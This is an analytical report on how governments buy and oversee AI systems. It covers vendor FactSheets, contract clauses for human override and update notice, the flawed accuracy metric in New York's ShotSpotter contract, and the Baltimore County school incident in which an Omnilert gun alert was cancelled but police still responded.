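The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, not whether it was true, so a vendor could score well with a detailed but misleading answer. The sample also includes only vendors that chose to take part in the coalition, and others may well disclose less.

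### Marketing, due diligence and dialogue

The researchers also interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies, and found that they wanted different things from the form. Many agency staff wanted it for due diligence before a purchase. They needed to know where the training data came from, whether the vendor would train on city data and whether the risks were acceptable. Vendors often saw the form as a way to attract customers, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product.

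This affected the answers. When asked about performance, one vendor reported a 70% to 90% reduction in report-writing time. The time saved is useful to a department with a backlog, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the faster reports contain errors.

The coalition's arrangements encourage vendors to use FactSheets as marketing. It publishes them in a searchable registry, where buyers may first learn about a product, and vendors generally have to complete one to join the coalition. Its reviewers mainly check that the form is complete, not that the answers are accurate.

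The two sides' views overlapped somewhat, however. A finance specialist at a small city cared whether a product solved the problem, not how it worked. Most of the vendors supported more rigorous evaluation, which could help a good product stand out.

Vendors also had reasons other than marketing to say little. The GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems* warns them that their answers may become public, and they feared that competitors would copy their methods. A confidential form might draw out more, but vendors expected public records laws to expose almost anything they wrote to a government. Others didn't have the information. A company that builds its product on another company's model, such as GPT-4, often can't find out what data that model was trained on.

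Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet can't support a rigorous technical evaluation by itself but is a good way to start a dialogue. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through a mandatory human review process. This is weak evidence of oversight, but a city can follow up by asking whether the reviewers work for the vendor or the city, how many outputs they check, and what happens when they disagree with the system. A privacy specialist described a vendor whose answers were imperfect but candid, because it trusted the city not to use them as a "gotcha".

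This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence about missing information. It comes from participants' accounts of their own experience, and the study didn't compare purchases with and without a FactSheet. A good list of questions for a phone call might work just as well. The researchers also volunteered in the coalition and worked with its leaders, though they still advised it not to certify vendors based on FactSheets alone and recommended adding independent audits, pilots and tests.

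A buyer can also give vendors a stronger reason to answer questions about oversight. Under the District of Columbia's *AI Procurement Handbook*, vendors submit a FactSheet with their proposal. Proposals can earn up to 75 points on technical criteria, including monitoring and correction, and up to 25 on price, so a vendor that avoids these questions risks losing the sale.

### Turning answers into contract duties

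A vendor has less reason to keep answering questions once a city has bought its system, so the coalition also wrote a Vendor Agreement, a set of standard terms that a city can attach to its contract. Gehami and colleagues, who worked for San José, wrote that the terms would give agencies "more teeth" on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), in an article with a co-author who also works for San José, called the FactSheet and the standard terms critical to reforming how governments buy AI.

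The coalition's terms cover human oversight, performance, monitoring, training and auditing, among other subjects. The District of Columbia uses almost the same headings in its own addendum, which requires the vendor to:

- give the city a way for a person to evaluate and override outputs, with the person's decision taking precedence;
- give the city the means to monitor performance, and report the system's accuracy;
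- monitor the system regularly and promptly report behavior that violates the addendum;
- make training available to staff, which may cover how to report errors and keep the service running if the system fails;
- provide the documents and personnel needed for an audit at no extra cost.

Failure to comply is a material breach, a violation serious enough to justify remedies such as ending the contract. The city can also order the vendor to stop using the AI system immediately. If the vendor doesn't resolve an incident promptly, the city can give it ten days to fix the problem or concede that the system is unsuitable.

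In July 2026, Everett, Washington, approved a $460,000 agreement with Govstream for an AI assistant that answers questions about building permits. The City of Everett's *Govstream Service Agreement* (2026) requires a human override, performance monitoring, staff training and access for auditors in wording close to the District's. The contract's *AI Supplemental Terms* allow 30 days to fix a problem instead of ten.

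Everett can also test the product before residents use it. The contract starts with a three-month, $70,000 pilot, and Govstream adds the public web and email channels only if the city converts the pilot into full service. During testing, city staff ask the assistant permitting questions and flag wrong answers and missing context.

These clauses are a clear improvement on a voluntary form, but some are easy to satisfy. The performance clauses require a vendor to help the city measure accuracy but set no minimum, so a vendor could report poor accuracy and still comply. A city can set a minimum in the contract, as New York did for gunshot detection. The override clauses set no standard for how quick or easy an override must be.

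Abbasi and colleagues propose making such duties easier to check by turning a principle into a requirement for how people and the system interact, and then into a clause the buyer can test. For human control, they suggest requiring that an operator can override every recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. Before accepting the system, a city can test this by giving dispatchers realistic cases, asking them to override some recommendations, and checking that the log contains both entries. A supervisor can later review the same log.

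### Notice before a model update

Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet* includes a sample answer about model updates for a program that classifies sounds. According to the answer, the model changes about once a year, and anyone who declines the update can't continue using the system. A city would learn from this before a purchase that it will have no choice about updates, but the answer doesn't commit the vendor to that schedule. If the vendor starts updating the model every month, the form is out of date, and the city has no remedy unless the contract provides one. San José was in a similar position with Wordly's updates.

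Under the District's contract addendum, the vendor attests that its FactSheet is accurate. It must also update the form every year and within 30 days of any substantive change to the system.

Even this clause does not guarantee notice before an update. A vendor could install a new model on 1 March, revise the FactSheet on 30 March and still comply, even though staff had used the new model for four weeks without knowing. The vendor might also argue that the change was not "substantive", which the clause does not define. The District has a separate notification clause, but its wording covers AI that the vendor had not previously reported. According to the handbook, that clause covers any change to the AI, but a vendor replacing one version of a model with the next could dispute this.

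Abbasi and colleagues recommend specifying how a vendor notifies users of changes in the system's behavior and who approves model updates. For the pothole system, a clause of this kind could require the vendor to:

1. give 30 days' written notice of any change that could affect the rankings;
2. let the city run 200 stored reports, including 60 in Vietnamese, through the new version;
3. keep the current version running until the new one ranks at least as many reports correctly in each language and the road department approves it in writing.

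Each part leaves evidence that a city lawyer can check: a dated notice, a test result and a signature. If the contract only required the vendor to "manage updates responsibly", the city and the vendor would argue about what that meant.

The stored reports would also help the city discover whether the vendor had broken the clause by failing to announce an update. If the system normally gives the same report the same ranking, staff can run the 200 reports every month and ask the vendor to explain any changes.

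Strict notice terms can delay corrections and complicate negotiations. Everett's plan describes an assistant that improves daily while staff test it, and a 30-day wait for every correction would defeat the purpose of the testing. The clause could instead take effect at launch and allow urgent security fixes with same-day notice. A vendor that runs one shared model for hundreds of customers may also refuse to keep an old version for a single city. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. If a city can't get a veto over updates, advance notice and a chance to test are still worth having, because staff can then check outputs more closely after the change.

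### Purchases without a negotiated contract

A city can add these duties only if it negotiates a contract, and often it doesn't. Johnson and colleagues concluded from their interviews that cities acquire most AI tools outside the formal process in which vendors compete and the winner negotiates terms. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025), an earlier draft with 18 interviewees instead of 19, reported that many tools bypass this process. Neither version includes a count of purchases, so the exact share is unknown.

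One cause is the cost threshold, the price below which employees can buy something without a competitive process. A procurement director explained that thresholds use price to measure risk. Price is a poor measure of risk for AI. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to the vendor, which might have used that information to improve its models.

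When employees buy a tool below the threshold, the city usually accepts the vendor's standard terms. When the city joins a contract that another government negotiated, it often can't add its own terms. In both cases, the city can still make rules for its own staff, such as requiring a dispatcher to approve every ranking, and it can stop using the tool. But it loses its best opportunity to require the vendor to build a usable override, keep logs, announce updates or allow audits.

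Under the formal process, cities often had to sign a contract before they could try a system. When harms appeared, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to, but cities seldom renegotiated. A paid pilot like Everett's reduces this problem by letting staff find faults before the city commits to full service.

Some cities have closed part of the gap. One sends every arrangement with a company, including donations, through a central procurement review. Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, which can also cover free and cheap tools. Reviewers need the authority to refuse a purchase. One IT director rejected a product after the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. She could do this because city policy made the review mandatory. Reviewers in other cities had no such power, and purchases went ahead even when vendors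 failed to meet the city's standards.

Shared contracts could also help cities. By August 2025, the coalition had an online hub with more than 50 AI contracts for other agencies to use. A small town that joins one of these contracts may get protections it couldn't have won alone, such as a good clause on overrides or updates that the first city negotiated. But cities that join later may also lack any protection the first city forgot to request, such as notice of updates.

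## Gunshot detection in New York: the vendor's staff review the alerts

Unlike Everett and the District of Columbia, the New York City Police Department (NYPD) set a minimum accuracy in its contract for ShotSpotter, a system that detects the sound of gunfire. The vendor, SoundThinking (called ShotSpotter until April 2023), owes the city money if accuracy falls below that minimum. Its employees listen to suspicious sounds and decide which ones to report to the police, so the city relies on the vendor for the first human check as well as the technology.

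### From a bang to a patrol car

New York's gunshot detection system uses microphones on light poles to pick up the sound of gunfire. An average installation has 15 to 20 microphones per square mile, according to *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023). New York has more than 2,000 in total, according to the *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, which the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial officer, published in June 2024.

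Software estimates where the sound came from by comparing when it reached each microphone. Sound travels about 340 meters per second, so if the bang reaches one microphone half a second before another, the shooter was about 170 meters closer to the first. Differences between several microphones narrow the location to a point. This is harder in a dense neighborhood, because sound that bounces off a building travels farther and arrives late.

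The software also classifies the sound, because firecrackers, backfiring cars and nail guns make sharp bangs like gunshots. It filters out sounds that are clearly not gunfire. An employee in one of SoundThinking's review centers listens to each remaining sound and either dismisses it or sends an alert to the police. The company designed this review to take less than 60 seconds. In June 2023, alerts reached the NYPD an average of 43 seconds after the sound.

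The alert includes the location, the number of shots and whether several people seem to be firing. It goes to the NYPD's operations division, then to the local precinct and officers' phones. In June 2023, dispatchers took an average of 50 seconds to send officers, who arrived three minutes later.

| Who | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| SoundThinking's reviewer | The recording, its waveform, how many sensors picked it up, the software's classification | Whether the sound counts as gunfire |
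| NYPD operations staff and dispatchers | The alert, a short recording, nearby police cameras | Whether and where officers go |
| Responding officers | The alert and recording on their phones, the scene itself | The outcome that police record |
| NYPD staff who monitor the contract | The vendor's scores, shootings reported by 911 callers or patrols | The number of known misses, by reporting them to the vendor |

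On San José's form, sending an alert would count as approval before action, because a reviewer must approve each alert before the police receive it. The software can dismiss a sound without anyone listening, however, so reviewers can stop a false alarm but can't recover a real gunshot that the software has discarded.

The NYPD could use its cameras and the recording as a second check before sending anyone. But in June 2023 it sent officers to every alert, so in practice the vendor's reviewer decided whether a patrol car went out.

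### The reviewers' work and training

Until 2011, SoundThinking had no reviewers of its own, and local police and 911 dispatchers assessed the possible gunshots. In January 2023, the Associated Press described a confidential 19-page document that guides the company's reviewers. Reviewers consider whether the sound has the rhythm of gunfire and whether its waveform looks like a Christmas tree on its side, but a compelling recording may outweigh everything else. According to a 2021 company statement, reviewers disagreed with the software about 10% of the time.

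Accounts of the reviewers' expertise differ. A SoundThinking employee testified in 2013 that the company liked to hire former soldiers, former police officers and musicians, and that trainees listened to hundreds of recordings and visited rifle ranges. Max, who heads the forensic science division of the Cook County Public Defender, found job advertisements that listed customer service skills and a preference for call center experience. Max also cites testimony from 2017 that new reviewers got two to six weeks of mentoring on the job. The Public Defender's office defends people against ShotSpotter evidence, but the advertisements and testimony don't depend on its opinion of the system.

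Experts told the Associated Press that the time limit could push reviewers toward calling a doubtful sound a gunshot. That may be the right choice, because dismissing a real shot could leave a wounded person without help. But the burden of a false alert falls on the police, who make a wasted trip, and on residents who meet officers expecting an armed suspect, not on SoundThinking.

A reviewer's decision can also become evidence in court. In a Chicago murder case, the software classified a sound as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer quickly relabeled it as a gunshot. The defendant, Michael Williams, spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence. The sound may still have been a gunshot, since the evidence could have failed to identify the shooter. SoundThinking denies that its algorithms were primarily responsible for his time in jail.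 KTVZ's *How AI-powered tech landed man in jail with scant evidence*, an Associated Press story, also reports that employees can change the location or the number of shots on request.

SoundThinking told the Associated Press that data from millions of incidents proved the value of human review. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice-recognition scientist, was unsure whether the software and reviewer together outperform the software alone and called on the company to test this. The company could run recordings of known gunshots and fireworks through the software, with and without a reviewer, and compare the results. The 10% disagreement rate isn't enough to settle the question because it doesn't show whether the software or the reviewer was right.

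### What the contract measures

When the NYPD renewed its ShotSpotter contract in 2021, it added a requirement that the system detect at least 90% of outdoor gunfire in the covered areas and locate it within 25 meters, with exceptions for silenced and small-caliber weapons. If performance in any borough falls below 90% in at least two months of a quarter, the city gets a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees.

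The score is calculated as follows:

published / (published + missed + false negatives)

"Published" means all alerts sent to the police. "Missed" means confirmed shootings that the system didn't detect. "False negatives" are shootings that it detected but that the software or a reviewer dismissed as something else. In February 2022, Manhattan had 105 published alerts, 25 missed shootings and five false negatives, so its score was 105 / (105 + 25 + 5), or 78%.

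A proper detection rate would count only real shootings in both the numerator and the denominator. The contract's formula instead treats every alert as a success, even if officers find that the sound came from firecrackers. If ShotSpotter had sent another 105 false alerts that month, the score would have been 210 / (210 + 25 + 5), or 87.5%. With 165 extra false alerts, ShotSpotter would have reached the 90% target without detecting any more gunfire.

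The effect of the number of alerts is visible in the real scores too.

| Manhattan | Published alerts | Missed shootings and false negatives | Contract score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 105 | 30 | 78% |
| February 2022 with 105 extra false alarms | 210 | 30 | 87.5% |
| July 2022 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| August 2022 | 153 | 17 | 90% |

ShotSpotter missed the target in July and met it in August, though the number of known errors fell only from 18 to 17. The score rose because the system sent 58 more alerts. August may have had more gunfire, more fireworks or both, and the score doesn't show which.

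In September 2022, Manhattan had 146 alerts and 19 known errors, for a score of 88%. Another 25 alerts, real or false, would have raised the score to 90%. July would then have been the only failing month of the quarter, and SoundThinking would have avoided the $23,173 penalty that it had to credit to the city. There is no evidence that its reviewers sent doubtful alerts to raise the score, but the contract rewards doing so. The amount at stake is small. In a letter replying to the audit, SoundThinking (2024) listed $90,756 in penalties from the second quarter of 2022 to mid-2024, just over 0.5% of what the city owed for the period at the fees given in the letter.

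The two kinds of error in the formula are still worth separating because they have different remedies. In February 2022, most of Manhattan's errors were shootings that the sensors never picked up, which more or better-placed sensors might fix. In July, 11 of the 18 errors were false negatives, which suggest a problem with the software or the reviewers. SoundThinking blamed noise and dense development for its problems in Harlem and moved or replaced sensors there, but that wouldn't help when a reviewer had heard a gunshot and dismissed it.

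### What officers found

The comptroller's auditors compared the alerts with what police found at the scene. The NYPD counts a shooting as confirmed if there is evidence such as shell casings, video, a victim, a witness or a 911 call. In June 2023, the results were as follows:

| Outcome | Alerts | Share | Average investigation | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as a shooting | 122 | 13% | Not included in the estimate | Not included in the estimate |
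| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% | 32 minutes | 411.2 hours |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% | 20 minutes | 15.7 hours |
| All alerts | 940 | 100% | | 426.9 hours for unconfirmed and unfounded alerts |

In the same month, ShotSpotter's contract scores ranged from 90% to 97% across the five boroughs. The confirmed share was similarly low in the other months the auditors checked. It was 20% in July 2022, 17% in September 2022 and between 8% and 13% in the first half of 2023. The auditors chose these months deliberately rather than at random, so the figures don't give a reliable annual average.

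The figure of 426.9 hours is a rough estimate. It assumes one officer per response, although two may attend, which would double the total. It also depends on when dispatchers recorded a final result, and the NYPD pointed out that officers may have left earlier or stayed later. The department added that officers already on patrol respond to the alerts, so no one is called in on overtime. Those officers still can't do other work while they search for casings.

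The NYPD mainly objected that an unconfirmed alert isn't necessarily false. A revolver doesn't eject its casings, and when someone fires from a car, the casings may stay inside it. Many alerts come at night, when officers can't get footage from private cameras. SoundThinking made the same argument and supplied five recordings that it described as obvious gunfire, though police had confirmed none of the incidents.

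This objection is sound. If police classified the confirmed and unfounded alerts correctly, the audit shows only that at least 13% of the June alerts were real shootings and at least 5% were false alarms. The other 82% were unconfirmed, so the share of real shootings could have been anywhere from 13% to 95%. In February 2025, Comptroller Brad Lander claimed that "false positives" sent police to backfires and other loud noises nearly 87% of the time, but that figure counts the unconfirmed alerts as false alarms along with the unfounded ones.

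But the uncertainty doesn't help the NYPD's case much either. The department told the auditors that detectives follow up on the overwhelming majority of alerts, but it doesn't track whether they later confirm a shooting. It could learn a lot by checking a random sample. Suppose detectives collected the private footage for 100 of the 771 unconfirmed alerts and found evidence of gunfire in 30. The best estimate would then be that about 231 of the 771 were real, raising the real share of all June alerts to 38%, with a margin of error from about 30% to 45%. Some real shots would still leave no trace, but the range would be far narrower than the current 13% to 95%.

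### A better measure for the review

The auditors recommended that the NYPD develop a more meaningful standard but didn't propose a formula. The department said it was open to suggestions but hadn't received any.

Replacing the contract's score with the share of confirmed alerts would create the opposite problem. SoundThinking could raise that share by sending only alerts about long bursts of gunfire, which are easier to confirm, and dismissing single shots. Police would make fewer wasted trips but miss more shootings.

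A city therefore needs at least two measures, with a limit on each. The first is the share of known shootings for which the system sent an alert. To calculate it, the NYPD would count only confirmed shootings, both among the alerts and among the misses. In the months the auditors checked, the highest share of alerts confirmed as shootings was 20%. If that share applied to Manhattan's 105 alerts in February 2022, the system detected 21 confirmed shootings and missed 30, a detection rate of 41% instead of 78%. The true rate might be higher, since some unconfirmed alerts were probably real, but false alarms would no longer raise the calculated rate.

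The second measure is the share of alerts that are false. The contract could set a maximum for unfounded alerts, and the police could publish the unconfirmed share separately until they know more about it. Because officers decide which alerts are unfounded, SoundThinking would want the right to challenge their decisions, and the recordings would help settle disputes.

Neither measure would reveal a shooting that the system dismissed and nobody else reported. Someone outside the company would have to listen to a sample of the dismissed sounds to find one. Privacy protections make this difficult. After a 2019 privacy audit by the Policing Project at New York University, the company said it had adopted recommendations to refuse requests for audio and keep the locations of its sensors secret. An independent listener working inside the review center might be an acceptable compromise, because the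 recordings wouldn't have to leave the company.

The city can also reduce wasted trips without the vendor's help. In an evaluation of ShotSpotter in Fayetteville, North Carolina, the Wilson Center at Duke University's law school suggested giving lower priority to single-shot alerts that no 911 call supports. Such a rule would delay help in some real shootings, so a city should first check past alerts to see how many victims the delay would have affected.

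### How much faster the police arrive

The NYPD and SoundThinking argue that speed matters more than the share of alerts that are confirmed, since a gunshot victim can bleed to death within minutes. In June 2023, officers reached the scene an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds after a ShotSpotter alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors, a difference of 1 minute 38 seconds. Public data had suggested an advantage of about five minutes, but the 911 figure in that comparison also covered robberies, burglaries and other emergencies.

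The NYPD objected that the auditors measured response times from the 911 call, although people often hesitate before calling. The auditors also left out the 43 seconds that ShotSpotter takes to send an alert. Measured from the shot, the police response time was 4 minutes 33 seconds with ShotSpotter and 5 minutes 28 seconds plus the caller's delay without it. ShotSpotter would therefore save 55 seconds if the caller dialed immediately and almost three minutes if the caller waited two minutes.

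ShotSpotter helps most when nobody calls 911. In June 2023, police responded to 940 alerts and confirmed 122 shootings, 33 of which had no 911 call. Those 33 shootings are the audit's clearest evidence of what ShotSpotter adds. The June figures probably understate the share of gunfire that residents don't report, because police use 911 calls to help confirm shootings. SoundThinking cites a 2018 NYPD estimate that 75% to 80% of shooting incidents go unreported.

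### The vendor's 97% accuracy figure

SoundThinking also claims that ShotSpotter is 97% accurate across all its customers. It hired the consulting firm Edgeworth Economics to check this. In its *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), the firm calculated an accuracy of 97.63% for 2022 and found that customers had reported false alarms for 0.36% of alerts.

The method counts an alert as correct if the police department doesn't report a possible error. When a department does report one, SoundThinking reviews it and decides whether the system sent a false alarm, missed a shooting, dismissed one or gave the wrong location for one.

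Suppose a city receives 1,000 alerts, of which 300 are false. The police report 20 of the false alerts, and SoundThinking accepts 15 of those reports. It also accepts ten reports of missed shootings. With these 25 recorded errors, the system's accuracy is about 97.5%, although 30% of its alerts were false.

New York's records suggest that its police may not report all false alarms to the vendor. They classified 5% of the June 2023 alerts as unfounded, about 14 times the false alarm rate that Edgeworth found across all customers in 2022. The difference could also arise because New York has more false alarms than other cities.

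Edgeworth tested whether customers that rarely complain distort the result. In an earlier edition marked as prepared for the company, Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), it removed the 10% of customers that gave the least feedback. Accuracy for 2021 fell only from 97.79% to 97.26%, so a few police departments that rarely complain do not account for the high figure. But the test would not detect the problem if most departments report few of the errors they see, because the remaining customers would be underreporting too. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) also criticized the 97% figure for lacking scientific rigor.

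Edgeworth recalculated the accuracy from SoundThinking's own records and decisions about each complaint. This is a bigger problem than SoundThinking paying for the check, which is no reason to assume that Edgeworth miscalculated. A stronger check would take a random sample of alerts, including those that nobody complained about, and investigate each one independently.

### Pittsburgh counts "productive" responses

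Pittsburgh's auditors reached a much more favorable conclusion with a different measure. In the City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025), they classified police responses from 2018 to 2023 as productive or unproductive. By their count, 63% of ShotSpotter alerts were productive, compared with 61% of 911 calls about gunfire.

The auditors counted a response as productive if it ended in an arrest, a warning or a report, but also if police recorded that no report was needed, as they did for about 45% of both ShotSpotter alerts and 911 calls. This last category may well include responses where officers found nothing. Without it, the productive share would be below 20% for both, which is much closer to New York's confirmed share.

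Pittsburgh's comparison with 911 calls is still valuable, and New York's audit has no equivalent for confirmed shootings. If police confirmed only 13% of the shootings that residents report by phone, a 13% confirmed share for ShotSpotter would reflect the difficulty of proving gunfire more than the performance of the technology. The NYPD could check this by recording the outcomes of 911 calls as it does for ShotSpotter alerts. The Wilson Center couldn't make this comparison in Fayetteville because the data didn't show whether officers had confirmed the reported gunshots at the scene.

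The Pittsburgh auditors also found that police set out about 63% sooner after a ShotSpotter alert than after a 911 call. This figure covers the time until officers set out, not until they arrived, so it isn't comparable with New York's.

According to the audit, residents reported gunfire to 911 just over 2,000 times in 2012 but only 780 times in 2024, while the number of confirmed gunshot injuries stayed at around 200 a year. Residents may have stopped calling because they expect ShotSpotter to alert the police, though the audit doesn't establish the cause. If that is the reason, a city that switches the system off can't count on 911 calls to resume immediately and would have to tell residents to start calling again.

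Pittsburgh has a second human check at the police bureau's Real Time Crime Center, where staff receive the alerts and can analyze the recording and look at nearby cameras. The audit has no figures on how often the center's staff disagree with SoundThinking's reviewers. Those figures would give the city its own evidence about the reviewers' work.

### Renewals and new contracts

The auditors advised the NYPD not to renew the contract in December 2024 without a more thorough evaluation. The department replied that a lapse could endanger the public and that it couldn't complete an evaluation in time. The auditors noted that it still had almost six months.

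On 5 February 2025, Lander declined to register the renewal. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), he did so because the new agreement contained an option for an extra year that the city's procurement rules didn't allow, and the NYPD had signed it without the necessary legal approvals. The audit didn't affect the decision, because the comptroller can consider only procedure when registering contracts. Lander also criticized the contract at the time for giving SoundThinking no reason to reduce false alarms.

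SoundThinking responded that the NYPD had asked for the extra year and that the contract did include performance standards and penalties. The penalties apply when the company misses gunfire but, as Lander objected, not when it reports false alarms.

Less than two weeks later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. Its accounts also record NYPD renewals in the first quarter of 2025. The announcement includes the 90% accuracy requirement and an average score of 94% in 2024, but no limit on false alarms. If the formula is unchanged, the city missed its best chance to fix it before the next renewal.

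Other cities have since used a renewal or a new purchase to renegotiate the terms. In September 2026, the city council of Springfield, Illinois, postponed a $1.1 million ShotSpotter renewal while the mayor sought changes to the agreement (Gardner Lara, 2026, *ShotSpotter stalls*).

Chicago ended its ShotSpotter contract in 2024 and then invited bids for a replacement. Nine vendors responded, but the city hadn't chosen one by June 2026, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department* (2026). Alderwoman Rosanna Rodríguez-Sánchez argued that the city first had to decide what the technology should do and whether it had been proven to do it. Mayor Brandon Johnson cited a University of Chicago study that found faster police responses since the cancellation. But the study left out responses to gunshots, and its author, Robert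 Vargas, told the council that a single before-and-after comparison couldn't establish the cause. On 18 November, the council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay, according to Lum's *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (2026). Awarding a contract quickly would be a mistake if the city hadn't yet settled how to count false alarms.

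Phoenix chose to continue with a different system, FireFLY, made by Crime Gun Intelligence Technologies. On 2 December 2026, its council approved up to $6.1 million over five years (Buchanan, 2026, *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*). FireFLY lets police listen to the audio almost immediately, so city staff can check a sound before sending a patrol car. An internal police evaluation found that response times in the targeted areas had fallen from 18 minutes to 12. That is a substantial improvement if the system caused it, but response times don't show how often officers responded to fireworks instead of gunfire.

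## Weapon detection in Baltimore County schools: a cancelled alert and a police response

In New York, SoundThinking's reviewers are in practice the only people who check a gunshot alert before police set out. Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, add a second check by having their own safety staff review alerts from Omnilert, a system that searches camera footage for guns. On 20 October 2025, the safety staff correctly cancelled an alert about a student at Kenwood High School who was holding a bag of chips. Armed police still came and handcuffed him, because the principal, who hadn't noticed the cancellation, had reported the original alert.

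### How an alert reaches the police

Software from the Virginia company Omnilert examines footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like firearms. When it rates a possible gun above a set threshold, the vendor's employees review the images before the school system receives them, as Matthews explains in *What is Omnilalert?* (2026).

The school system's Department of School Safety, the owning department in this case, then either validates the alert and notifies the county police or cancels it. After a cancellation, nobody is meant to take further action. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes this process but leaves out the vendor's reviewers.

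On San José's form, this would count as approval before action, because the police hear of a threat only after trained staff have confirmed it. But principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, "for awareness purposes". According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Any of them could call for officers, so the approval step controlled only the official route to the police.

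Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the incident and reported in November 2025 that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that the school system received over two years required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would produce about 400 alerts to the schools, and fewer than four would require a call to the police.

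A lawsuit by the Kenwood students cites the inspector general's investigation as evidence that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this overstates the rate, since some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Still, the figures mean that staff must routinely tell each other that an alert needs no police response, and in a school system with thousands of alerts, that message must get through almost every time.

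### The evening of 20 October

Taki Allen, then 16, was waiting outside the school with three friends for a ride home from football practice. The table combines the school system's timeline with details from the inspector general and the lawsuit. A court has not yet tested some of those details.

| Actor | What they knew | What they could do | What they did, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's software | Camera images | Flag an object for review | Flagged the item in Allen's hand, allegedly with a 90% probability of a gun, by 7:04 p.m. |
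| Omnilert's reviewers | The flagged images | Dismiss the images or forward them | Forwarded them; the alert went out at 7:04 |
| School safety staff, with a county police employee | The alert and its images | Validate the alert and notify police, or cancel it | Cancelled it at 7:05–7:06 |
| Principal | The original alert and video; hadn't noticed the cancellation | Contact the safety office or the school's police officer | Contacted the police officer at 7:17 |
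| School police officer | The principal's report and, according to the lawsuit, a screenshot | Ask whether the alert was still active, or call the local precinct | Called the precinct after 7:17 |
| County police | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon | Check the report with the safety office; decide how to approach the students | Arrived at 7:23, then handcuffed and searched Allen |

In their lawsuit, the students describe the ending slightly differently. They allege that six police cars had surrounded them by 7:21 and that officers handcuffed all four, according to Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026). In both accounts, at least 15 minutes had passed since the cancellation.

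### Where the cancellation got lost

The cancellation reached the principal's phone. She had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. A careful reviewer should enlarge the image, but doing so made the principal more likely to miss that other people had already cancelled the alert.

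She told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds. The lawsuit alleges that she took no steps to verify whether the alert was still active. Her account partly contradicts this, though it's unclear whether she tried to reach the safety staff before or after contacting the school's police officer.

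The lawsuit alleges that the principal sent a screenshot of the alert to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to the police department. A screenshot doesn't update when the alert is cancelled. Because it was after school hours, the officer also called the local precinct. The officers who drove to Kenwood were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon", a description that left out the doubt about the object and the decision that it was harmless.

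One of the three people who cancelled the alert was the police department's own Maryland Safe Schools facilitator, who works with schools on safety. Communication about the cancellation therefore failed within the police department as well as between the school system and the police. It is unclear whether the school's police officer had received the cancellation. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's finding that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

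Sending an alert to many people makes this kind of failure more likely. Suppose each recipient has a 5% chance of overlooking a cancellation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one overlooks it is 23% with five recipients and 54% with 15 (1 − 0.95^15). Most people who overlook a cancellation won't call the police, but over thousands of alerts, somebody eventually will.

Alerting principals early does help if a student really has a gun, because they can lock the doors a minute or two before the safety staff finish their review. A school system could keep this advantage by telling principals to secure the building immediately while the safety office decides whether to call police. Principals would still need to be able to call police themselves if they see a gun in person or can't reach the office.

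### Whether the system worked as designed

Omnilert maintains that its system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. A company spokesperson attributed the alert to the lighting, the bag's coloring and the way Allen held it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. The inspector general also found that the bag alone hadn't triggered the alert, and pointed to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand. When police showed Allen the image, he disagreed that it looked like a gun.

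The company's statement is reasonable as far as the software is concerned, because a detector that never flagged a harmless object would probably miss many real guns. Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a 17-year-old killed a fellow student in January 2025. A student injured in the attack alleges that the system was running but failed to identify the handgun beforehand. A limit on false alarms alone could make such misses more common, as with gunshot alerts.

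The statement is less convincing as a defense of the vendor's reviewers. School and police staff looked at the alert and decided within two minutes that there was no threat. The reviewers may have made a mistake or followed a policy of forwarding anything doubtful. The school system could find out which by asking Omnilert for its forwarding rules and having safety staff re-examine a sample of forwarded images without knowing the original reviewers' judgments.

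The school system should also check the alleged 90% probability. A principal who reads that there is a 90% chance of a gun has good reason to worry, even if nearly all alerts need no police response. If the number is reliable, about nine in ten alerts with that score should involve a real gun. The inspector general's figure of under 1% covers alerts with any score, so it doesn't prove that the 90% was misleading. But the school system has two years of alerts and could count how many of those scored near 90% involved a gun. If few did, the vendor should correct the score or stop showing it to staff.

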